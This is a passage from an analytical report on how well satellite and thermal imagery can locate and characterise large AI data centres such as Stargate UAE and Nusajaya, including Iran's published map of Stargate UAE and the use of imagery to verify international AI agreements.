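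Entries are also hard to keep up to date. Epoch AI lists only two high-resolution images for Nusajaya and one for Stargate UAE. The Stargate UAE image was already more than a year old when Khazna finished the buildings.

Cost probably explains part of this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 100 sites would cost $1.2 million a year. That is a lot for a research organisation but very little for a government, or for a bank lending billions to a developer. Clouds can also spoil images, probably more often in rainy Johor than in the Gulf.

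### Iran's map of Stargate UAE

On 3 April 2026, five weeks into the war, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a video threatening Stargate UAE. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) names him as Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari. The video opens with a blurred satellite view of the desert, then switches to sharp night-vision footage, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). TechSpot reports that it also showed a photograph of several chief executives from the partner companies.

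The video included a purported map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which called it "not publicly known" in the September report carried by The Straits Times.

Epoch AI had probably worked out the location before the video appeared. Its entry includes a November 2025 image of the two buildings and discusses what would happen if contractors started eight more in December 2025, which suggests that the passage dates from about then. But the entry's current version dates from November 2026, and Epoch AI could have bought the image later from an archive. It is therefore unclear whether Epoch AI's public directory listed the site before April. If it did, Reuters may have meant only that the location was not widely known and that officials had not confirmed it.

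It is also unclear how Iran found the site. It may not have needed especially good satellites, because many people know about a construction project with more than 5,000 workers. The map does show that keeping the address out of press releases gave the campus little protection. Judging by these reports, the video didn't reveal how much computing the site would have, and the site still had none in April 2026.

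### What stays out of sight

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. According to the study, images can't show chips or other indoor equipment but are still valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

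The doubt about estimating power now looks weaker than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's results suggest that an analyst can estimate a site's power capacity well enough to tell a 100 MW campus from a 300 MW one. It is harder to estimate how much power the site actually uses, because a finished hall looks much the same whether its servers are busy, idle or missing.

Heim and Pilz's point about chips still stands. Epoch AI estimates the number and type of chips at each site, but it relies on other evidence. Where it can, it starts with the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier and divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs. At Nusajaya, where the owner is unknown, it relies on which chips were available.

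Satellite images also cannot identify a data centre's customers. The allegation that Alibaba was using Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre came from a newspaper investigation, and satellite images could not have confirmed or refuted it. This is the most serious gap for officials who enforce the new American limits on supplying Chinese companies.

Thermal images may eventually help show whether a site is running. They record heat rather than sunlight, so a working hall should look warmer than an empty one. *HotSat-2*, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish large buildings but not individual fans. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones.

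In December 2025, SatVu released an earlier thermal image, of the largest cryptocurrency mining centre in the United States. One of its executives said such data shows activity "as it occurs — not weeks later", according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. But the image was probably about two years old, because the satellite that took it had failed in December 2023. SatVu sells these images, so its claims need independent testing. For now, outsiders usually learn from a site's owner that it has started up. For instance, Telecompaper's report that commissioning had begun at Stargate UAE was based on a Khazna announcement.

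### Could images help verify an AI agreement?

Recent papers on verifying international AI agreements mostly agree that satellites can find very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that they can't rule out a determined state hiding larger sites.

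By that standard, images work well for the big new campuses. Nusajaya and the first stage of Stargate UAE are both at least 20 times the threshold. The older parts of these markets are harder to follow, because Khazna's existing data centres are, on average, only a little above the threshold and those around Kuala Lumpur are well below it. Images are least useful for small data centres in ordinary commercial buildings. If the UAE spreads the rest of its 5 GW campus across the country, outsiders will have more sites to find and follow.

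The threshold will also correspond to more computing as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. At the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI expects for Stargate UAE in 2028, 10 MW would support the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s.

Verification would require inspectors to find a site and also check what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate ways to check chip use, including security features built into chips, devices that monitor the traffic between them, and protection for whistleblowers. It lists satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements. Heim co-wrote the paper, and its position is consistent with his earlier doubts.

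*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so it is practical to follow them from the factory. Most data centres have nothing to do with advanced AI, so inspecting them all would waste effort and intrude on sensitive government sites. Developers can also train one model across several sites, which makes the size of any one site less informative.

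The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from Epoch AI partly support this. Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's advanced AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed them for only 15%. Its coverage of sites has since roughly tripled, so the gap is probably smaller now. An inspector who knows only a chip's owner doesn't know where to go, though, and Scher and Thiergart themselves think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and construction.

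A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests a more modest use for satellites: detecting "major discrepancies" between what a country declares and what it has built. They could probably do this. With Epoch AI's typical error, an image would very probably reveal a campus with twice its declared power, but not one with only 20% more than declared.

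Overhead images have already made this kind of check possible at Colossus. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image in October showed 12 turbines, and by then xAI had approval for 15 permanent ones. The check was unusually easy because the turbines stood outdoors and the permit gave an exact number. Checking a limit on how many chips a site may hold, or on what they may do, would require inspectors inside the building.
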